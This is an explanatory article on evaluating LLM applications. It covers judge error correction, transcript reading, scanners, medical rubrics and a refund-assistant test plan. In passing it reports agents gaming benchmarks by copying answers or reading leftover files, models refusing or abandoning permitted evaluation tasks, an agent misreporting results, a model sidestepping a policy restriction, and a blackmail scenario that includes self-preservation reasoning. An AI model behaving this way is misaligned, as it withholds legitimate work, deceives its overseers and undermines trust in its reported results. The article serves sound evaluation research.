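On two other points, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. LMArena objects that open models had 40.9 percent of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8. But Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9 percent covers only fully open-source models, and adding their 29.7 percent for open-weight models gives nearly 39. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on Arena data, which raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a related test called ArenaHard. LMArena objects that this test has only 500 questions and uses an LLM judge, so the gain may not carry over to real voters. The experiment still shows that the data help developers prepare for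 questions of this kind.

### Correcting a pass rate

If the shop knows how often its LLM judge is wrong, it can correct the pass rate. Suppose experts have labelled a sample of replies, and the judge passed 98 percent of the good ones and 50 percent of the bad ones. It then grades 1,000 new replies and passes 80 percent. These passes are a mixture:

observed pass rate = 0.98 × true rate + 0.50 × (1 − true rate)

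Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

true rate = (observed pass rate + share of bad replies failed − 1) / (share of good replies passed + share of bad replies failed − 1)

true rate = (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.48 = 62.5%

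The judge passes about 612 of the 625 good replies and about 188 of the 375 bad ones, for a total of about 800 out of 1,000. The shop would have believed that one reply in five was bad, when the true figure was three in eight.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. The raw figure, 80 percent of 1,000 replies, has a sampling margin of 2.5 points. If the experts labelled 100 good and 100 bad replies, Lee and colleagues' method gives the corrected figure, 62.5 percent, a margin of about 10 points, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. If the experts had instead graded 200 random new replies without using the judge, the margin would have been 6.7 points. Lee and colleagues found the same with real votes from Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to improve on the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough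 on an easier benchmark. A judge like the shop's therefore saves work only if the shop can reuse its error rates for later batches.

### When the correction fails

Reusing a judge's measured error rates requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on new replies as on the labelled sample. This is the formula's most important assumption, and it is often doubtful. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, calls the assumption plausible but untested for pairs of human reviewers.

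Suppose the shop installs a new assistant with more polished replies, and the judge now passes 70 percent of the bad ones instead of 50. If the observed pass rate is still 80 percent, the true rate is (0.80 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.30 − 1), or about 36 percent. If the shop kept using the old error rates, it would calculate 62.5 percent and not notice the mistake. The Center for AI Safety's evaluator became too lenient in much the same way when it went from grading older models to grading newer ones.

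Fiedler shows that a judge can reverse a comparison when it grades one model less accurately than the other. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, acting as the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the resulting error.

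The formula's denominator explains why. It is 0.48 for the shop's judge, so any error in the numerator roughly doubles. It was 0.09 for Mistral Large grading Gemma's biology answers, which multiplies errors by about eleven. When it is zero, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts can't help tell them apart. Small labelled samples cause a similar problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset came out below zero.

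Fiedler got better results with a method that starts from each model's human-labelled accuracy and uses the judge only to adjust it. This method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims if those rates differ. For the shop, that means having people label some replies from every new assistant before trusting the judge's score for it.

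The formula also treats the experts' labels as the truth. If the supervisors miss the same bad replies as the judge, the judge will seem accurate and the corrected rate will be too high. A judge may also miss whole categories of failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for a commercial assistant that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge reports no failures, that is almost no evidence that the assistant has none.

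## How does reading transcripts become evidence?

An LLM judge can only look for failures that someone has described in its prompt, so a person first has to find them by reading transcripts. One reader's impression of a few conversations is weak evidence, so evaluators have borrowed open coding from social science. In this method, people read without a list of categories, take notes and build the categories from the notes.

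### Six refund transcripts

The online shop would begin with a random sample of its refund assistant's conversations. The six below are invented. A program graded each one by checking whether the shop's database ended in the expected state, as τ-bench does. A reader who knows the refund policy wrote a note on each without seeing the grade.

| | What happens | Program's grade | Reader's note |
|---|---|---|---|
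| A | A kettle arrived broken. The assistant confirms the customer's identity and refunds $40 at once. | Pass | Paid before she agreed |
| B | A customer wants to return a toaster. The assistant offers $25 and asks whether to go ahead. He asks how long it will take, and the assistant pays. | Pass | Took a question for a yes |
| C | A customer writes from an unknown email address and gives only an order number. The assistant sends $60 to a new card. | Fail | An order number doesn't prove identity |
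| D | The order system times out. The assistant tells the customer that the order doesn't exist. | Fail | Turned a system error into a false statement |
| E | A coat arrived torn. The customer asks for a refund, then decides she would rather have a new coat. The assistant confirms this and sends one. | Fail | Nothing wrong |
| F | The assistant checks the customer and the order, waits for a yes and refunds $15. | Pass | Nothing wrong |

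The program and the reader disagree about conversations A, B and E, half of the sample, even though their totals are similar. The program passed three conversations and the reader approved of two.

*AI Evals* advises readers to note anything that makes the product less useful, even if the model isn't to blame, and to leave the causes for later. Beginners should concentrate on the first failure in each transcript, because later ones often follow from it. In D, the assistant might next send the customer looking for a receipt, which would have been unnecessary if it had retried the order system. The readers for *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how agents fail, logged every failure with its step number and a reason, then marked the earliest one from which the agent did not recover.

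### From notes to a count

The reader now groups similar notes. Notes A and B go under "acts without consent", C goes under "accepts weak proof of identity" and D goes under "presents a system error as a fact". E shows a fault in the test, so it goes on a separate list. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests ending with about five to ten groups.

Each group needs a definition that someone else can apply. A second reader might not count B, since the customer never objected. The shop could settle this by defining the failure as "the assistant moves money or changes an order before the customer has said yes to a message describing that action", which covers both A and B. The second reader then labels new transcripts without seeing the first reader's labels, and the shop measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Once the definitions are final, someone has to relabel the early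 transcripts, as the *AgentRx* readers did.

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of coding agents that divide up their work, two people built categories from 50 runs and then labelled all 1,062, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.77.

The last step is to count the failures. If 12 of 100 random transcripts contain an action taken without consent, the rate is 12 percent, with a sampling margin of about 6 points. Conversations picked because customers complained are a good place to look for new failures, but the shop can't calculate a rate from them. *AI Evals* recommends including some random transcripts in every batch, since they may contain failures that complaints and other signals miss. The shop also can't use a rate from someone else's application. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that such figures describe only the tasks and systems in the study. Its author's first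 list of categories left out the failures that turned out to be most common in the project.

### When to stop reading

*AI Evals* recommends reading at least 100 transcripts and continuing until new ones no longer add a failure type or change a definition. Qualitative researchers call this point saturation. It doesn't mean that the list is complete, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. The chance of seeing a failure at least once in n random transcripts is

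chance = 1 − (1 − failure rate)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 2 percent of conversations, someone who reads 100 transcripts has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, of seeing it at least once. With 30 transcripts the chance is only 45 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes 149 transcripts.

If the reader finds no cases in 100 transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no cases about 5 percent of the time, which is the usual cut-off for a 95 percent limit. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of transcripts. A shop with 10,000 refund conversations a month could therefore have up to 300 thefts a month and find none in a sample of 100.

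These figures assume that the reader recognises the failure every time. A reader who notices four cases out of five has an 80 percent chance of finding the 2 percent failure, and the upper limit on the failure rate after finding none rises to almost 4 percent. If a failure happens once in 1,000 conversations, reading 100 transcripts gives a less than 10 percent chance of finding it, and the shop would need to read about 3,000 to reach 95 percent.

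### Scanners

Few teams can read 3,000 transcripts, so they use scanners, which are programs or language models that search every transcript for a particular pattern. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes how to build one. Researchers from METR and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, helped write the paper.

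In one example, models scored lower than expected on a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the scores.
2. Organise the transcripts. They removed incomplete runs and put 1,247 transcripts from four models into a database.
3. Read some. In several low-scoring runs the agent had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed those in other words.
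4. Narrow the question. It became whether refusals were causing the failures.
5. Build the scanner. They told a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to a refusal even to attempt the task. At first it sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it.
6. Check it against human labels.
7. Use the results. They counted the refusals for each model and could rerun the affected attempts.

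The researchers ran all this in Inspect Scout, a free tool that UK AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool can search thousands of transcripts in parallel. It includes ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and calls to unavailable tools.

Two figures describe a scanner's accuracy. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

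F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 400 human-labelled transcripts, the refusal scanner had an excellent F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. (The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 for this result, so it is unclear which model produced it.) But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and the researcher validating the scanner also wrote the labels. Dubois and colleagues then used the scanner's errors to revise a definition and tested the new version against the same labels. *AI Evals* recommends a separate set of labelled examples for the final check, because a scanner can fit too closely to the examples used to improve it.

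Other scanners have had mixed results. For *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents working in pairs, human experts gave the same label as the scanner in 48 of 50 randomly chosen runs. But in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), reviewers confirmed only 40 of 60 steps that a model had labelled as a change of plan. The reviewers checked only steps the model had flagged, so their check doesn't measure how many changes of plan it missed.

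As with LLM judges, agreement between two automatic annotators doesn't replace a human check. For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the researchers each read 100 transcripts to define failure types, then had two automatic annotators label 10,000 transcripts. They aimed mainly for high agreement between the annotators and achieved it.

### What UK AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

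UK AISI has published the most detailed example of what a transcript review can reveal about a set of scores. It gave nine models, labelled A1 to A4 and B1 to B5 by developer, ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises. The newest model from each developer solved 55 percent of the exercises at least once. Staff then read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the exercises and used searches and scanners to find out how often the problems they found occurred.

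| Model | What the transcripts contained |
|---|---|
| B4 | About 30 percent of attempts consisted almost entirely of refusals |
| B5 | 10 percent of attempts contained a standard refusal sentence, and 31 percent a warning about the developer's usage policy |
| B1, B2, B3 | Fewer than 75 percent of messages used a tool, although the setup called for one nearly every time |
| A3, A4 | Hardly any step-by-step reasoning, although UK AISI had set it to "high" |

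B4 was the most serious case. It had a tool for submitting the flag and used it to submit apologies, calling it 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A pass rate counts all of these attempts as failures to solve the exercise. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

B1, B2 and B3 tended to give up. On ten exercises that no model solved, 20 to 60 percent of their messages claimed the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The tools themselves worked, since malformed calls were negligible.

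The scanners used GPT-4.1, which UK AISI found more reliable when given one message at a time than a whole transcript. Each scanner cost about £30 for 90 transcripts. The study has weaknesses, most of which UK AISI points out. The team had no strict procedure for reading transcripts, ran the scanners on only some of them, and only spot-checked the output. The refusal counts for B4 and B5 are more reliable than the share of messages in which a model gave up, because the counts come from simple text searches rather than a language model's labels.

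### Scores that are too high or too low

Refusals made B4 look less able than it may have been. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many errors of this kind, some making agents look less able than they are and others more able. The paper argues that a pass or a fail can't show whether an agent has the ability being tested, would do as well in real use, or did something harmful on the way.

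Some apparent progress on benchmarks comes from shortcuts. Agents have copied answers from benchmark datasets they found online and fixed bugs by looking up a later version of the code. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading files left over from earlier attempts. Princeton withdrew one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included items from the test. In other cases, the score understated the agent's ability. Researchers raised performance on a hacking test by 10 percent just by installing missing software.

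Kirgis and colleagues tried the method on the airline half of τ-bench, with 13 models. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the expected answer broke the airline's policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model passed in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

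That doubling probably overstates how much the faults had lowered the models' scores. The average on the 25 deleted tasks must have been 1.6 percent, and removing tasks that models fail raises any score. The automatic search also looked only at failed runs, so it could not find tasks that were too easy to pass. But the faults are real, since Amazon researchers had separately flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of them were on both lists.

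GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on the corrected test, but they differed in a way that would matter to an airline. In 13 tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini to give in and break the policy.

Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections. One is that evaluators should just build better benchmarks. They should, but the airline tasks show how hard it is to foresee every fault, and somebody had to look at the runs to find these. Another is that language models do most of the reading, so their errors replace those of the benchmark. This is a serious problem, since GPT-5 flagged 35 airline tasks as faulty and the researchers agreed with only 23, a precision of 0.66. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better, at 0.73. An evaluator who deleted every task GPT-5 flagged would have thrown out 12 sound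 ones, so scanners of this kind are useful for deciding what to read, but their flags shouldn't be treated as final.

### The model that failed by helping

A third objection is that only outcomes matter in the real world, but outcomes can be hard to judge. In one task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a distressed customer wants to move his flights by two days, but the airline doesn't allow changes to his basic economy ticket. The agent is supposed to refuse. The policy also lets any passenger change cabin, and tickets in the higher cabins can be changed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model used these rules to upgrade the ticket first and then move the flights, which the benchmark recorded as a failure.

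Anthropic's launch announcement calls the solution legitimate but notes that in other contexts, getting around a restriction this way could count as gaming the rules. The technical report on the model is more critical. It describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the policy, and reports that the behaviour disappeared when the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a change. The customer was clearly better off with the upgrade than with a refusal, but an airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that they can't be changed might well prefer the refusal, which the benchmark counts as correct.

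Anthropic also corrected this and other faults in the airline tasks. On the original version, Opus 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4.5 had scored almost the same, 70.1 and 70 percent. On the corrected version they scored 87.8 and 77.4 percent, a gap of about ten points that the faults had hidden. The new figures deserve less trust, however, because Anthropic both made the corrections and sells the models.

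### Readers who find what they expect

Anthropic had a commercial reason to interpret the flight transcript favourably, but readers can also be too suspicious. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s with recent research on whether AI systems scheme against people. It argues that much of this recent research relies on anecdotes, and that researchers who worry about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

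Dubois and colleagues recommend shuffling the transcripts and hiding from readers both the scanner's verdict and the result the researchers hope for. The shop should also hide which assistant produced each transcript, though readers may still recognize a model by its style. For example, UK AISI's A1 once announced that it was giving up in a message that began "My dearest friend".

A language model's suggestions can sway readers just as an LLM judge's verdict can, a risk that *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also raises. *AI Evals* advises reading 30 transcripts before asking a model for suggestions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, showed people the model's labels only after they had chosen their own. The model's labels then revealed some cases that the people had overlooked, so it is worth consulting a model after readers have made their own judgments.

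Selective quotation is a related problem. One message with a memorable phrase like "My dearest friend" doesn't show how A1 usually writes. UK AISI checked with a scanner, which found emotional or idiomatic language in about 30 percent of A1's messages. Anyone who quotes a transcript should include such a count and say how they chose the example. A count can't correct for a bad definition of what is being counted, however, and two readers with the same expectations may accept the same bad definition.

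There is also little proof that the whole procedure leads to better applications. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends it but acknowledges that no controlled study it cites has shown this.

### What happened and why

A reader who sees only an agent's final answer will miss some failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents doing scientific research, gives the example of an agent that reports a result its own code doesn't produce. The reader needs the code and the logs to notice the mismatch. Similarly, the reader of transcript D needs the time-out message to know that the order may exist after all.

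Even a complete transcript doesn't show why a model acted as it did. The model's written reasoning can mislead, just as LLM judges' explanations can leave out what influenced their verdicts. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied test scenarios in which a model resorts to blackmail. The model sometimes wrote about preserving itself, which looks like a motive. To measure how much a part of the reasoning affected the decision, the researchers kept the text up to a given point and had the model write the rest again many times. They found that the sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision.

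*ReplayRCA* (2026) applies the same idea to actions. It restores the agent's environment to the step where a reader thinks the run went wrong, replaces the action and lets the agent continue. As a control, it replays the original action from the same point, because the agent might have recovered on another attempt even without the change.

effect of the action = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

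Suppose the shop replays transcript D 20 times, replacing the false statement with a second call to the order system, and 16 runs succeed. If 6 of 20 replays with the original statement also succeed, the mistake lowered the success rate from 80% to 30%, a drop of 50 percentage points, not 80.

The method requires an environment that behaves identically each time, and it tests only the steps and replacements that someone thought of. The shop can rerun the assistant's next message as often as it likes, but to continue the conversation after that message, it would need a simulated customer, whose replies may differ from what the real customer would have said.

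## How can numbers and expert judgement be combined in one evaluation?

A team that has read its transcripts and sorted the failures still needs numbers to find out how common each failure is and whether the next version has fewer. It can read transcripts before counting failures, count before reading, or do both at once and compare the results. The best choice depends on how much the team already knows about how its application fails.

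### Reading first, counting first, or both

For a new application, it helps to read example outputs before setting criteria. *AI Evals* advises against starting with a detailed rubric because reviewers who are checking outputs against a list overlook problems that aren't on it. Reviewers' idea of a good answer also changes as they read, which is known as criteria drift. For similar reasons, the guide advises against writing tests before building a feature, except for rules that are clear in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor.

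Anthropic recommends writing tests early, even for planned features an agent can't handle yet. Two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases, and writing the test forces them to settle the question. The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. The online shop already has a refund policy, so it can test the identity check before the assistant talks to any customers. But it can't foresee that some customers will take "your request is being processed" for a refusal.

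Counting failures before reading outputs suits a team with more outputs than anyone can read. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives agents 100 tasks in electronic patient records and checks their work at 670 points. The InclusionMed Collaboration's *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project for evaluating medical AI, ran ten leading models on this benchmark and counted 912 failed checks. Just over half were failures of clinical reasoning, but clinical reasoning was also the most common kind of check. The median failure rate was higher for carrying out actions (17.4 percent) and for documentation (14.6 percent) than for reasoning (12.8 percent). Kimi K3 failed 34.3 percent of its documentation checks and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 10.1 percent, so a hospital considering Kimi K3 should start by reading the notes it writes.

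Using numbers and expert judgement together suits a decision that is hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) scored models with rubrics, had a panel of doctors compare the models' answers with answers written by other doctors, and monitored live traffic. All three methods favoured the newest model. The panel preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to the doctors' over 3,500 reviewed responses, and the share of live health answers with a possible factual error fell by 71 percent in two months. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent evaluations would be, because OpenAI ran all three and feedback from its network of doctors shapes both the rubrics and the models. OpenAI also published only the fall in the error rate, not the rate itself.

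Results can also seem to disagree because the two methods covered different cases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the product scored 59.0 out of 100 on OpenAI's own rubric-based test. Doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6 percent of the answers safe and accurate. But the test overrepresents hard conversations by a factor of 3.5, and an answer loses points for leaving out useful things. To learn from such a disagreement, a team should apply both methods to the same cases and read the failures, including the roughly 28 in the doctors' trial.

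### From a doctor's opinion to a score

Rubrics written by experts are the main way to combine judgement with numbers. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart, reports that 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each criterion describes something that an answer might contain and has a weight between −10 and 10. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A language model, originally GPT-4.1, decides separately for each criterion whether the answer meets it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets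 out the calculation:

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. Suppose the rubric for the warfarin question had the five criteria below. Only the last comes from HealthBench, and the rest are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the missed dose if it is still the same day | +7 | Met | Met |
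| Says to tell the clinic that monitors the treatment | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |

Once doctors have written grading criteria, other people can use them to evaluate products the doctors never saw. Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and graded the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2 percent of the available points. They scored much higher on accuracy (54.2 percent) than on completeness (21.6 percent), partly because the doctors wrote the rubrics for somewhat longer answers.

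Specific criteria were much better than general ones at finding errors. When the criterion was only that an answer be free of factual errors, 93.4 percent of the summaries passed. But where doctors had named a particular false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2 percent of the summaries made that claim, as did 28 percent of those that had passed the general check. One such claim was that blood levels should be checked every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

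Agnoli and colleagues also had a program check whether the pages that Google cited supported the summaries' statements. The results were unrelated to accuracy on the doctors' criteria, and summaries with no citations scored as well as the others. A company that used citation checks as a cheap substitute for medical review would therefore not have measured the accuracy that the doctors assessed.

### Does the grader agree with doctors?

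To test GPT-4.1 as a grader, Agnoli and colleagues compared it with doctors on 3,000 graded examples. They averaged the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the doctors, and the doctors scored 0.681 against one another. Other models can be worse graders. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor.

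Matching the average doctor is not a high bar, because doctors often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts, usually from two doctors per case, and found that the doctors disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Some doctors being stricter than others explained little of the disagreement. Differences between individual doctors accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and leaving out the seven most unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

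Missing information mattered more. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Even missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained. Still, evaluators can supply missing information. The shop should show its graders the order record and refund policy next to each transcript, so they don't have to guess whether a customer was entitled to a refund.

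These studies tested agreement on only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation, and these figures don't measure how well GPT-4.1 grades them.

### What a weighted sum loses

In the warfarin example, Answer A recommends a dangerous double dose but still scores higher than Answer B, which is safe but incomplete. This can happen in any weighted sum, because enough good points outweigh one bad one.

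*ClinConsensus* sets a minimum instead. Every case has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets fewer than ten gets no credit. This catches answers that say very little, but not Answer A, which covers nearly everything. *PhysicianBench* passes a case only if every check succeeds. CHI-Bench, a test of healthcare administration, requires work to pass both a program's checks and a rubric, and the best score in the *InclusionMed* comparison was 25.3 percent. But all-or-nothing scoring treats a missing sentence in a note as seriously as a wrong prescription. The ten models passed about 86 percent of the individual checks in *PhysicianBench* but only half of the cases.

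*AI Evals* suggests a sensible compromise in which a team reports the share of outputs that pass every check, but groups the checks by severity, separating failures that block a release from those the team can tolerate.

The weights are also open to question. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people set HealthBench's weights without a transparent rationale, and proposes generating criteria automatically from medical guidelines, which gives each criterion a source that others can check. But no guideline can determine how many points plain language is worth compared with a list of warning signs.

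Averaging over conversations then hides differences between types of question. HealthBench itself has become less useful for comparing models. OpenAI reported scores rising from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 67.2 for GPT-5 with reasoning, and by late 2026 the *InclusionMed* researchers dropped the benchmark because eight models of very different ability scored too close together. They kept its 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions and adjusts scores for length. At its launch in April, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. The November results by category show large differences between current models:

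| Model | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Patient communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 62.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 57.5 | 36.4 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 21.0 | 61.4 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came sixth of 22 models in the overall *InclusionMed* ranking, and its score for clinical decisions is close to Gemini's. Its score for safety and ethics is 30 points lower. Unsafe advice could explain this, but some of the low scores may come from blocked answers, because *InclusionMed* counted a case as a failure if a provider's safety filter blocked the answer and ten retries failed. Only reading the outputs would show how many of the low scores have this cause.

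### A different grader for each job

In guidance from January 2026, Anthropic recommends using programs wherever possible, LLM judges where a program is too rigid, and people mainly to check the judges. It advises developers to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to an application tend to have large effects, so a small test is enough to detect them. The guidance then describes how to keep the tests fair:

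- Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on each task.
- Every task should have a known solution that passes all the graders. If a strong model fails a task in 100 attempts out of 100, the task is probably broken.
- Tests should cover cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. When Anthropic tested only one side of such a choice, it risked producing an agent that searched the web for almost everything.
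- Each LLM judge should grade one quality and have the option of answering "unknown".

Anthropic also prefers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents find valid approaches nobody expected. Grading the result works for most programming tasks, but the refund assistant must also get the customer's consent before it pays, so the shop has to grade that step too.

After release, Anthropic adds monitoring, user feedback and regular reading of transcripts. Each method has gaps. For example, users seldom explain what went wrong, and monitoring finds problems only after they have reached someone. Anthropic compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up, but the comparison holds only if the layers miss different problems.

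### An improvement that made things worse

Teams need these tests even for changes that look harmless. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on three kinds of task: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following formatting instructions. Commey then added general rules of the sort developers often put in prompts. The table shows how many of the 30 cases per task Qwen 2.5 passed.

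| Prompt | Data extraction | Answers with citations | Formatting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 of 90 |
| Basic plus generic rules | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 of 90 |
| Full "improved" prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 of 90 |

With the generic rules, the total hardly changed, but extraction gained 18 cases and citations lost 17. The full prompt raised the total by 17 percentage points, so a team that looked only at the total would be even more tempted to use it, although users would have got ten fewer properly cited answers out of 30.

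The direction of the effect also depended on the model. The same generic rules raised Llama 3's citation score from 19 to 22. The study is small and used old models, ran each case only once, and generated many of the cases from templates. Its citation test checked only for citation marks and expected words, not whether a source supported the claim. The study shows that such trade-offs happen but doesn't estimate how often, and Commey concludes only that developers should rerun task-specific tests after every change to a prompt.

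### A complete plan for the refund assistant

Suppose the online shop wants to know if assistant B is ready for its customers. All the figures below are invented.

The shop takes real requests from the past few months and removes the personal details. It picks 100 routine requests, 100 for partial refunds and 200 in which the customer's identity is in dispute. Disputed cases make up half the test but only a fifth of live requests, because mistakes there cost the most. In 100 of them the person is the real customer, since an assistant that turned everyone away would score well if they were all impostors. A language model plays each customer from a script based on the original request.

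Next, a supervisor reads 100 transcripts without a rubric and sorts the problems into groups. Some of them need no test. The assistant never said when the money would arrive because its instructions didn't ask it to, so the shop adds a line to the instructions. The failures that remain become a rubric:

| Criterion | Grader | Result of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes only to the person who placed the order | Program | Severe error |
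| The customer said yes to a description of the refund before it happened | LLM judge, with a supervisor checking every reported failure | Severe error |
| The amount follows the policy | Program | Conversation fails |
| Statements about the order match the shop's records | LLM judge | Conversation fails |
| The customer learns what happens next, with a date or number of days | LLM judge | Conversation fails |
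| The tone is polite | LLM judge | Counted separately |

Two supervisors then label 240 transcripts without seeing each other's verdicts. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labels for each type of failure, with plenty of bad examples, so the shop adds transcripts that a search flagged as likely failures. Under the guide, a single trusted expert could decide. A second expert costs more, but the supervisors' disagreements led the shop to add the words about a date to the fifth criterion.

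The shop uses 40 of the labelled transcripts as examples in the judge's prompt and another 100 to improve it. It keeps the last 100, half good and half bad, for a final check. On those, the judge passes 49 of the 50 good conversations and fails 45 of the 50 bad ones. The shop can use these error rates to correct its pass rates, as described in an earlier section.

The shop now runs each of the 400 requests three times in each of three wordings, including one with typos and missing details, for a total of 3,600 conversations. In the first round, the weighted pass rate is 92 percent, but the assistant sends money to an impostor twice. The shop had set the limit for this error at zero before the test, so the high pass rate can't make up for it. A programmer changes the refund tool to work only after a separate program confirms the customer's identity. The shop then repeats the test with 200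 new disputed cases, because the old ones guided the repair.

Finally, the shop runs a pilot with 300 real customers and randomly assigns half of them to the assistant and half to its staff. A supervisor who doesn't know which is which reads the conversations. The result fits on one page:

| | Routine | Partial refund | Disputed identity | All, by live mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of live requests | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
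| Test requests | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Pass rate, corrected for the judge's errors | 95% (±7) | 89% (±8) | 86% (±7) | 92% (±6) |
| Lowest and highest of three wordings | 94–96% | 86–92% | 81–90% | 90–94% |
| Passes all three runs, uncorrected | 86% | 78% | 72% | 82% |
| Money sent to the wrong person (limit: 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refunds without a yes (limit: 2 per type) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Pilot: supervisor approves the assistant | 84 of 90 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 133 of 150 |
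| Pilot: supervisor approves the staff | 83 of 90 | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 136 of 150 |

The margins are wide because the judge's error rates come from only 100 transcripts. Without that uncertainty, the margin on the overall pass rate would be about 3 points instead of 6, so labelling more transcripts would narrow it more than running more tests. The nine conversations about each request are also counted as one when calculating the margins, because they are too similar to count as separate requests.

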